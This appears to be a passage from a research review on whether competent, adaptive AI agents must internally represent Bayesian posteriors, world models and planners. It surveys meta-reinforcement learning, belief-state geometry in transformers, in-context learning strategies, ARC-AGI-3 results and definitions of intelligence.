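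The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well. Translating a network's memory state into counts gave the correct counts and nearly the same output. The networks often simulated the Bayes-optimal agent poorly. When the researchers translated the counts into a network memory state and let the network continue from there, its outputs were sometimes clearly wrong. They suspect that the networks keep distinctions that the Bayes-optimal agent drops, such as the difference between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. A single pair of counts would then correspond to several network states, and no translation could pick the right one. The method may also have added to the errors, because it translated only the two to four main directions of variation in the memory and set the rest to their average.

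The successful direction is weaker evidence than it seems. On the slot machines, the researchers could often translate an *untrained* network's memory into the correct counts about as accurately as a trained one's. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after every history, so a good enough translator can work out the counts from that state. Finding the posterior in a network's memory therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

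Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that had no running memory and instead received a window of recent observations. Short windows badly hurt performance, but in some of the prediction tasks, a window as long as the episode almost completely restored it. A network with such a window receives all the raw observations so far at every step, so near-optimal prediction doesn't require a memory that is updated like a posterior.

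### What reward leaves out

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the simulation test on a wider range of tasks. Some had slot machines whose arms switched between good and bad during the episode. In the Tiger task, the agent loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger and gains 10 if it opens the other door, which hides a treasure. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger's location, and the report it gets is correct 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the version. In the harder versions, the tiger also has a 10% chance of moving at each step.

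The study compared two kinds of recurrent network, both of which passed their memory through a narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers before choosing an action. One kind learned only from reward. In the other, the memory learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate part learned to act on the result.

On the slot machines and the easier Tiger tasks, both kinds of network earned close to the Bayes-optimal reward. But only the predictive networks had narrow-layer states that closely matched the Bayes-optimal ones in both directions. The reward-trained networks had an equally narrow layer, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. The larger recurrent layer failed to match even in the predictive networks, and removing a penalty that kept the narrow layer simple made the match worse on most tasks. Letting reward shape the memory as well didn't help further.

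These results make sense because a predictor has to output accurate probabilities, which usually change when the posterior changes, whereas an agent trained on reward only has to choose good actions. In the Tiger task, opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than about 91% sure where the tiger is. Below that point it should listen or wait, and well above it, small differences in confidence don't affect the choice. Training on reward therefore does little to make the network represent those differences accurately.

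*Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* also suggests that an agent can adapt well even with a poor posterior over tasks. This 2025 paper takes ordinary recurrent agents that have already learned to adapt and, without retraining them, fits probability distributions over tasks to their memory states. The resulting estimates were overconfident under several modeling assumptions. The fitted distributions may be partly responsible, since the agents' training did not require a measure of uncertainty.

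### Belief states in transformers

Most recent work on internal posteriors studies transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The training data usually come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can maintain a belief state, the posterior over the current hidden state. For some processes, the possible belief states form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that small transformers trained to predict the next symbol reproduce this fractal in their internal activity, where a linear readout can recover it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

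Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behavior of two simulated agents that respond to each other. An observer who treats the pair as one system needs a belief over every combination of hidden states. If each agent has three hidden states and there are two possible actions, that belief takes 17 numbers. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the agents' starting states are uncorrelated, the belief always splits into one part per agent, which takes only 7 numbers in the same example. The transformers used the split form. Linear readouts recovered each agent's belief state with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

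They then changed the network's internal activity to match a different belief about one of the agents. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what a Bayesian with the new belief would predict. This is better evidence than a readout because it shows that the network uses the represented belief to make its predictions, rather than merely recording the history. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

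Those transformers had trained on the process they were predicting. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models 20,000 symbols each from hidden Markov models, most of which were invented for the study. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then leveled off. After that, linear readouts recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

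Balcells and colleagues tested whether the models represent only next-symbol probabilities. In one of their four families of processes, these probabilities determine the belief state, so no linear readout can distinguish the two. In two other families, the models' activity revealed the belief state more accurately than the next-symbol probabilities could. Changing the represented belief shifted the predictions in the expected direction, but this may have happened only because the change also altered the represented next-symbol probabilities. It is still unknown whether the rest of the represented belief affects later predictions.

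The models also predicted less well than their internal representations would allow. On four representative processes, one of the larger models was only as accurate as a predictor that uses the last 4 to 11 symbols. For most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on the model's internal activity predicted the next symbol better than the model itself. A system can therefore contain a good approximation of the posterior without behaving optimally. The reverse happened in Kuo and colleagues' reward-trained networks, which behaved nearly optimally without matching the Bayes-optimal states.

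### Some prior for every undominated policy

The complete class theorem, an older result, derives Bayes-optimality without assuming any training. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) credits it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published it in 1947. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

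*Complete Class*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates the proof with two possible worlds. Action A is worth 2 in both worlds, B is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. None of these actions dominates another, but tossing a coin to choose between B and C is worth 5.5 on average in each world, so it dominates A. On a graph with one axis per world, the undominated choices are the mixtures of B and C, which form the line between them. If the two worlds are equally likely, every mixture has an average value of 5.5 and no available choice has a higher one, so every mixture is Bayes-optimal for an even prior.

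With more environments, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected rewards in the different environments. Mixing policies fills in the space between the points, so the achievable points form a convex set. The points that would improve on an undominated policy lie outside this set, and a flat surface separates them from it. The tilt of that surface gives each environment a weight. When scaled to add up to 1, the weights form a prior under which no policy has a higher expected reward than the undominated one.

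Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that the theorem still holds for infinite classes that are suitably bounded and closed, if performance varies continuously from one environment to the next. Without such conditions, an undominated policy may be only a limit of Bayes-optimal ones. Suppose we estimate an unknown number from one measurement *x* with normally distributed error of variance 1, and we want a small squared error. Reporting *x* itself is undominated but not Bayes-optimal for any prior. With a normal prior centered on 0 with variance *K*, the best estimate is *xK*/(*K* + 1), which approaches *x* as *K* grows. Some limits of Bayes-optimal policies, however, are dominated.

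The prior in this theorem comes from the observer's calculation and need not be anywhere in the system. In an 11-pull version of the game with the two slot machines, a player who always pulls right is undominated, because any policy that ever pulls left does worse on the machine that favors the right arm. The theorem therefore provides a prior for this player, which must favor that machine by at least 1,024 to 1 because ten results against the right arm, each halving the odds, must not change the player's choice. The player acts as if it were almost certain which machine it had, but it contains only the rule "pull right" and has no memory to update.

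Even a real learner may be Bayes-optimal for more than one prior. The scorekeeping player that breaks ties in favor of the right arm is Bayes-optimal for every prior that gives the right-paying machine a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. An observer can't tell from the player's choices which of these priors to attribute to it, and the player stores only a score.

A comment on the forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* makes the same point by quoting the essay "Winning isn't enough". Such arguments show that an observer can model a sensible system's behavior as Bayesian, but not that the system decides by writing down probabilities and maximizing. As a competence premise, being undominated is also much weaker than being Bayes-optimal for a known distribution of tasks. A player who always pulls right, whatever the true odds, satisfies it, but meta-training on an even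 mixture of the two machines would penalize that player heavily.

### Where the inference to an internal posterior fails

A system can still be Bayes-optimal for a known task distribution without containing the posterior. The clearest case is when some of the information in the posterior can't affect what the system does. Suppose five pulls remain on the two slot machines. A right-hand lead of 6 points means odds of 64 to 1, and a lead of 9 means odds of 512 to 1, but neither lead can disappear in five pulls. The best policy pulls right every time in both cases, so a Bayes-optimal player can use the same memory state for both. A player who also had to predict each payout would need a different memory state for each lead. The theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* likewise require memory to keep a distinction only if the system's tasks depend on it.

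A narrow task distribution can remove the need for a posterior. As Ortega and colleagues point out, an agent trained in a single maze learns the way through that maze, while one trained on a broad class of mazes learns how to explore new ones. Each may be optimal for its own distribution. Even when tasks vary, a Bayes-optimal policy may never find out which environment it is in, because the search would lose more reward than it would gain. Training in a single environment can also sometimes produce an agent that learns new tasks. A network with finitely many memory states must keep returning to some of them during a long run. Ortega and colleagues observe that each stretch between two such returns can act like an episode of a new task, so training on one long stream of data may amount to unplanned meta-training.

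Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Kuo and colleagues tested networks on a slot machine with 11 arms and only six pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays one tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the winner. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the winner five times earns an average of 25.55, while trying the ordinary arms one by one earns 14.4. The predictive networks learned the optimal policy. The reward-trained networks learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use its payout to pick the winner. They also fell short on the hardest Tiger task, in which the tiger moves and reports are only 70% reliable. The proof that the *best* network is Bayes-optimal doesn't apply to networks that fall short of the optimum, and for most realistic tasks nobody can compute the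 optimum to check how close a network is.

Finally, the task distribution limits even a perfectly trained network. Suppose training uses only coins that land heads with probability 0.6 or 0.8. The Bayes-optimal predicted probability of heads is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it never falls below 0.6, even for a coin that always lands tails. A real network might not follow the Bayesian rule for such a coin. A run of 100 tails has a probability of about 10^−40 under this distribution, so it would almost certainly never occur in training, and its effect on the average loss is negligible. The network's prediction after such a run depends on how it generalizes.

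To test generalization, Kuo and colleagues trained networks on the moving tiger with 70% reliable reports, then gave them 80% reliable ones. The predictive networks scored −15.9 on average, near the optimum, and the reward-trained networks scored −25.6. The reward-trained networks had already done worse on the version they trained on, so this gap isn't purely a failure to generalize. In another test, the researchers trained networks on the 11-armed machine with the winning arm always among arms 1 to 5, then moved it to arms 6 to 10. The predictive networks adjusted significantly faster, but only through further training that changed their weights.

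## Adaptation within the context of a frozen model

After meta-training, a recurrent network adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed. Large language models can adapt in a similar way, but their memory is mainly the text in their context. To use in-context adaptation as a competence premise, we have to specify how well the model must end up performing and how much experience it gets.

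*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable measure. A model makes *T* attempts at the same task *M*, without a label that identifies the task. Each attempt starts afresh, but the rules of the task stay the same and the record of earlier attempts stays in the context. The model's in-context regret is its ordinary regret, the gap between the informed optimum and its expected reward, summed over the attempts.

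A premise could require the last of these gaps to be small on average over a distribution of tasks, and the first to be clearly larger. The second requirement excludes policies like the wall-follower, which ignore earlier attempts and so have the same expected reward in every attempt. Even when performance rises, the model may not have learned about the task, because the record of earlier attempts might only remind it how to format its answers. An experimenter can check this by swapping in a record from a different task and seeing whether the improvement disappears.

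Sublinear regret is defined over an endless run, whereas a context has a maximum length. The models Lin and colleagues trained could hold 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for three attempts per game. Sublinear regret must also hold in every environment of the class, while a model can do well on average over tasks and still fail at rare ones. But real systems can satisfy this weaker premise, and no finite system can have sublinear regret on the noisy slot machines from earlier.

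### Recognizing a stored task or learning a new one

A model can satisfy this premise in two ways. It may have stored the training tasks in its weights and use the context only to identify the current one. Or it may infer the task from the context by a method that also works for tasks outside its training.

Suppose each task is a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, plus noise with variance 0.25, and training used only the slopes 1 and 3. The model receives some points and predicts the next *y*. If the true slope is 1, a single point at *x* = 1, *y* = 1 favors slope 1 over slope 3 by about 3,000 to 1, so a recognizer is almost exactly right after one point. A learner that starts with a standard normal prior over slopes estimates 0.8 from the same point and needs more data. But if the true slope is 1.6, more points only increase the probability that the recognizer assigns to slope 1. After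 16 points at *x* = 1, *y* = 1.6, the learner's estimate is 1.58.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test with eight slopes per task. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained a transformer on sequences of up to 16 noisy examples. They then compared its predictions with those of the best recognizer for the training set and of ridge regression, which is optimal when tasks are drawn from the whole normal distribution.

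With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recognizer, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. The change happened at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data per task eventually made the transformer more like the recognizer, while above it, more data made the transformer more like ridge regression. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

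Even just above the threshold, the main transformer had trained on about 3,900 sequences from each task, so it had ample opportunity to memorize them. It also did as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where a recognizer does badly. To test whether the transformer might be a recognizer that stored tasks only approximately, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored task in the ideal recognizer with a narrow distribution of similar tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified recognizer on new tasks.

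The result complicates the argument that meta-training leads to Bayes-optimal behavior. The recognizer has the lowest possible training loss because its prior covers exactly the training tasks. The transformer learned new tasks only because it did not reach this optimum. A premise that required Bayes-optimality on the actual list of training tasks would therefore include recognizers and exclude the transformer, which learns more widely.

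The two strategies also require the network to remember different things. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depended only on the current one. To recognize one of 64 equally likely chains, a network needs six bits from the context, and its weights can supply that chain's transition probabilities. To learn a new chain completely, it has to estimate 90 independent probabilities from the context.

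Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. The recognizing circuit turns every pair of neighboring states into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the sequence. The average, called a task vector, indicates which chain the sequence comes from, and a later layer uses it to retrieve that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted one chain's task vector while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain.

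The learning circuit is an induction head. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. If state 4 has occurred ten times and state 7 followed it six times, the circuit gives state 7 a probability of about 60%. It computes the one row of the transition table it needs from the sequence each time, so it doesn't have to build the complete table. The recognizer does contain complete tables, which were stored in its weights during training.

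An observer can't always infer the strategy from the type of circuit. Gibson and colleagues showed that the task-vector circuit can also learn new chains if the vector is large enough and the training set is diverse enough. Testing a network on tasks outside the training set is an easier way to find out whether it can do this.

### Why the ability to learn new tasks can fade

More training can remove a network's ability to learn from its context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a network that classifies an item using labeled examples in the context. The network first learned to use whatever pairing of items and labels the context contained. With further training, it relied increasingly on pairings stored in its weights, though it still used the labels in the context to help pick the answer. The two strategies coexisted between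 about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which the first faded.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It studies regression, classification and a game with urns. In the urn game, each urn contains eight types of ball in unknown proportions, and the network predicts the next draw. A recognizer averages over the urns from training, giving more weight to those that fit the draws so far. A learner uses counts from the current urn, so if a type has come up *c* times in *n* draws, the learner gives it probability (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 8).

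Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two. After *N* training steps on *D* tasks, the log odds in favor of the recognizer are

γ*N*^(1 − α) ΔL(*D*) − ΔK(*D*).

Here ΔL is the recognizer's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every task. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. They fitted α, γ and a third constant, which sets the strength of the penalty, to the predictions of trained networks.

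Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity penalty favors the learner. As *N* grows, the recognizer's lower loss counts for more, until the two are equally weighted at

*N*\* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1 − α)).

If α is 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL makes the learning strategy last four times as long. More training tasks raise the ratio because they take more storage and because a dense set of them reduces the recognizer's advantage. Widening part of the network lowers the ratio by reducing the complexity penalty, so wider networks memorize more.

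With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. It also led Wurgaft and colleagues to disagree with Raventós and colleagues, who had found that above their threshold, more training only brought the network closer to ridge regression. In the urn game, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly toward the recognizer even with many tasks. They suggest that a threshold may just mark where the drift becomes too slow to notice.

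Gibson and colleagues found evidence for a second kind of threshold. With fewer than about 94 chains, recognition develops before the induction head can form. With more, the induction head forms first, and recognition later replaces it. The delay grows so steeply with the number of chains that a curve fitted to it goes to infinity at about 7,000. Beyond that point, the network probably can't store and retrieve the chains reliably however long it trains. A separate extrapolation gives about 5,000, so the exact figure is uncertain.

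The lower threshold depends on how quickly the circuits develop relative to each other. Slowing the development of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain during training, which speeds up recognition, raised it about tenfold. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar order of events in a model of documents on different topics. Specializing takes more data as the number of topics grows, but finding the in-context solution does not. With enough topics, the in-context solution therefore comes first and lasts longer, but the specialized solution eventually replaces it.

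Training performance is a poor guide to adaptive competence because a network can improve on its training tasks while losing the ability to learn others. The premise therefore has to specify the tasks on which the final network must do well, and these may be far from the training set. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, with sufficiently diverse training, a network can handle tasks from regions with zero probability under the training distribution.

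### Training a model to learn from its own attempts

In the experiments so far, the network receives its data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a record of situations, actions and rewards that it produces itself. The model also has to explore to do this well.

Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced an early method, algorithm distillation, in 2022. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its learning histories, from first attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the preceding history, using a context that spanned several attempts. On a two-armed slot machine, a history would begin with pulls of both arms and end mostly with pulls of the better one. To predict the later pulls, the transformer has to infer from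 the payouts which arm is better. It can then improve its choices on a new machine as its history grows, without any change to its weights.

Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced the decision-pretrained transformer in 2023. It learns to predict the best action in a situation, given some past interactions with the same task. Training requires knowing the best action for each example, but doesn't require learning histories. As in Ortega and colleagues' analysis of imitation, the trained model's behavior is close to Thompson sampling, which gives it a way to explore.

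Lin and colleagues reward a language model directly for learning. Their method, ORBIT, has the model play the same game three times in a row and rewards it for the total number of wins. A model that wins each game with probability 0.4 gets 1.2 wins on average. One that sacrifices the first game to gather information and then wins each of the others with probability 0.8 gets 1.6. Training can therefore favor exploration even when it means losing the first game.

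The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The test games, which weren't in the training set, were a maze in which the model saw only its immediate surroundings and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The researchers compared ORBIT with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same training games but rewarded the model for each game separately. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the success rates on the third attempt were as follows:

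| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Separate games | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Three games in a row (ORBIT) | 0.55 | 0.59 |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt in both games, as the premise requires. On Mastermind, the model that had trained on separate games did worse than the untrained one, so good play on familiar games doesn't guarantee the ability to learn new ones. But a player who knew the maze or the code would presumably win every time, and after two attempts the ORBIT model's success rate was still more than 0.4 below that optimum. The experiment couldn't show whether a longer record would close the gap.

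### Language models in unfamiliar games

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language-model agents in unfamiliar environments tend to commit too early to actions suggested by their training, instead of looking for hidden constraints and available tools. The strongest models have since become very good at ARC-AGI-3, a demanding test of exploration from the ARC Prize Foundation. It consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. The player receives only a 64-by-64 grid of colors and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026).

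The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. That baseline includes the actions people used to work out the rules. The best possible play by someone who already knew the game would be a stricter standard, since that person could skip the exploration.

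The best verified score for a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026 and 7.78% by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December.

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. A second harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records.

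| Model | Chosen notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort (September) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

The model matters as well as the harness, although the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of preserving reasoning and condensing the record for the older GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's best score on the public games under the official harness had been 13.33%, so tripling it gives only about 40%.

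In each row of the table, the model is the same and the difference comes mainly from what the system retains. In-context adaptation is therefore a property of the model and its harness together, so a premise about a "frozen model" has to specify both.

The games are also good evidence that the models do more than recognize a stored task, because they can't recall the rules of an unfamiliar game, though they may still recognize parts of it. A player who has seen keys and doors elsewhere can guess what a key-shaped object does, and then has to learn only how this game combines familiar elements. Most adaptation outside artificial settings like regression probably mixes recognition and learning.

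### Where the learned state is

When a frozen model adapts, it must store what it learns during the run somewhere other than its weights. This can be in the network's activations, the text of the context, or notes and files outside the network. A claim about the system's internal structure means something different in each case.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes as it processes its input. The task vector of Gibson and colleagues is an example, and finding it required tracing circuits and intervening on them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a context on these numbers is mathematically equivalent to a small change in the weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *a* by a matrix *W*, and the context shifts that input by Δ. The output is then *W*(*a* + Δ). The layer would give the same output for the unshifted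 input *a* if its weights were

*W* + (*W*Δ)*a*ᵀ/|*a*|²,

because *a*ᵀ*a* equals |*a*|². The added matrix has the simplest possible structure, a single column times a single row. But it depends on *a*, so a different input generally requires a different change. The result is a useful way to describe the computation, but it doesn't mean that the network stores one new set of weights for the task.

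The learned state can also be the text itself. A transformer can recompute its activations from its weights and the full context, so the text preserves everything the run has added. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes the context as a list of past attempts and rewards, each written according to some rule. The simplest rule copies every attempt in full.

A full copy of the record trivially satisfies the earlier information bounds, even if the network can't use any of it. An interesting theorem would have to be about what the network computes from the record, or limit the record's length, as condensing does. If a harness replaces a thousand moves with a page of text and the model continues to play well, that page must contain whatever the model still needs from those moves, unless other notes or the current screen supply it.

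The third possibility is a file or program outside the network. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a language model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests the program against its record of the game, and plans by running it. Without any change to its weights, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Schema, compared with 13.33% with the official harness. For the Schema score, the researchers took games that scored below 80, reran them with more reasoning effort, and kept the better result.

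Schema comes closer to Wentworth's picture of an agent than any of the learners discussed so far. It has a world model, written in ordinary, readable code, that predicts what each action will do, and a separate planning process that consults it. But the designers of the harness imposed this division, so Schema's success doesn't show that competence requires it. ARC Prize observed something similar in GPT-6 Astra, which wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state. ARC Prize describes its harnesses only as ways of carrying notes or reasoning forward, so they don't seem to have imposed the rules. That still doesn't show that a competent player has to write such rules.

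Experimenters can test whether a store matters by swapping its contents between two runs, as Gibson and colleagues did with task vectors. Suppose a system has learned two games that look alike but have different rules. If swapping its notes makes it play each game by the other's rules, the notes contain the part of the learned state that distinguishes the games. If nothing changes, the system must be getting that information from somewhere else, such as the preserved reasoning or the record of moves. If the notes are the system's only memory of past moves, deleting them removes everything it has learned about the game, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

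## Arguments for and against requiring learning

If one competence premise implies another, every theorem that follows from the weaker premise also follows from the stronger one. Strengthening the premise therefore makes a theorem easier to prove, to the point that a premise no system satisfies implies any conclusion. But a theorem with a stronger premise applies to fewer systems.

For the same environments and the same permitted loss, adaptive competence is the stronger premise. A robot that delivers nearly as well as possible in each of fifty cities without a domain index to tell it which city it is in could do equally well with the index, because it could ignore it. But a robot that has to find out where it is performs worse while it does so, so a premise about learners has to permit a larger loss than one about experts. Once the permitted losses differ, neither kind of competence implies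 the other over a finite run.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two agents of this kind. One soon finds a routine that earns 0.9 per step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps their totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 steps. Suppose the first agent is instead an expert that starts with its routine and can't learn. Only the expert would meet a premise that requires a total of at least 80 in the first 100 steps, and only the explorer would meet one that requires at least 920 in the first 1,000.

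A learner can also become an expert. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes an "intelligent system" that practices a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of its ability at that task. Only the skill program runs during the final test. If a learner has become good at many goals in one city, the recovery theorems apply to its frozen version. Such a system satisfies both kinds of premise at different times, so the dispute is about systems that satisfy only one.

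### Knowledge that someone put in beforehand

Chollet argues for measuring learning mainly because skill at a known task reveals little about the system itself. Its makers can produce the skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Given enough examples, a table that answers each new situation by looking up the most similar one it has stored could play any video game well. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

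Skill is better evidence of general ability in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill through abilities that also apply to other tasks. A chess program may owe all its skill to its programmers, and Chollet thinks people who call the program intelligent are confusing it with the intelligent process that produced it.

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than its designer's knowledge, determines its behavior. They don't recommend complete autonomy, since a system with no built-in knowledge could only act at random at first. In their view, learning lets a designer build systems that work in environments the designer doesn't know.

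Removing the domain index meets part of this demand, because nobody can then build the identity of the robot's city into its program. The program can still contain any amount of general knowledge about cities, and extensive training can still produce adaptive competence for a single distribution of tasks, as it did in the transformers that only recognized stored regression tasks. Chollet would also control for general prior knowledge, the amount of experience and the difficulty of generalizing, which is much more than a premise about regret requires.

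Requiring learning also helps experimenters look for structure. They can run the same program in several environments and check whether its memory state changes with the environment, as the memory-separation results imply it must under their conditions. They can't make this comparison if the program is only meant for one known environment.

### Accounts of intelligence

Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a strong emphasis on learning and adaptation. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to deal with possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, rather than with a fully known environment. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

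They turn this idea into a score for any policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. A single policy must act in all the environments without being told which one it is in, so the score measures its average adaptive competence.

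Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, gives the most direct argument for building learning into that theory. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes an intelligent agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan. Building a model means starting from ignorance and updating on observations. Kosoy proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact. To learn which environment it is in, an agent must therefore converge to optimal behavior in that environment, whichever one it is.

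Kosoy wants this guarantee for each environment separately because we observe only one universe, and good average performance over many possible universes doesn't ensure good performance in ours. Kosoy also points out that evolution selected people for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet people can write code and design rockets. This is some evidence of a guarantee that covers many environments, but people might instead have a large collection of tricks that each work across a moderate range of tasks.

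A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* goes further and claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret that vanishes in the limit under some natural prior. The claim depends heavily on which priors count as natural, because dogmatic priors can make almost any policy look optimal.

Authors differ on which premise they want. Legg and Hutter observe that solving a hard problem at once takes experience, while solving it eventually may take only the patience to try a vast number of solutions. For them, intelligence is learning as quickly as the problem allows. Chollet likewise defines it by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill. Both accounts favor a premise that the agent succeeds by a deadline over one that guarantees success only in the limit.

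It is also unclear how much a definition of intelligence should count in a dispute about agent structure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. A system could be agentic without being intelligent in Chollet's sense, as chess engines seem to be.

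### The chess engine

Suppose someone gives a chess engine the rules of the game. Before each move, the engine works out the position after every legal move, then the positions after every possible reply, and so on. It scores the last positions it reaches, for example by counting pieces, and chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means scoring 30^4 = 810,000 positions.

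The chess engine has all three parts on Altair's list: its rules are a world model, its look-ahead is a search for plans, and its scores represent its values. The model is also separate from the search, as Wentworth requires. Yet the engine learns nothing during play. Facing many different opponents doesn't force it to learn, because a move whose worst outcome is good works against all of them. Levine ranks chess engines between thermostats and humans on a scale of agency, as systems that plan many moves ahead but do not choose or revise their goals.

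Learning is therefore not necessary for agent structure. A theorem that derives structure from learning could still be true, since it would apply only to systems that learn, but it would leave out some of the clearest examples of agent structure.

Legg and Hutter's score has a related problem as a guide to structure. They describe a simple learner that records the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. They rank this learner above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. That ranking is sensible as a measure of generality, but it puts a learner with no planner above Deep Blue, which has one.

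A wide environment class rewards looking ahead to some extent. In another of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb it for none. After climbing, it slides down and earns 16 times what resting would have earned on that step. The table learner rests unless it happens to climb at random, while an agent that adds up its next two expected rewards climbs. But Q-learning, which has neither a transition model nor a search, could also learn to climb.

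Those who want to require learning can reply that the engine lacks the right kind of world model. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a world model that starts without information about which world the system is in. A theorem that concludes a system has such a model needs a premise about learning, because a system with the finished model built in performs at least as well. If the conclusion requires only a model, a planner and values, the engine satisfies it.

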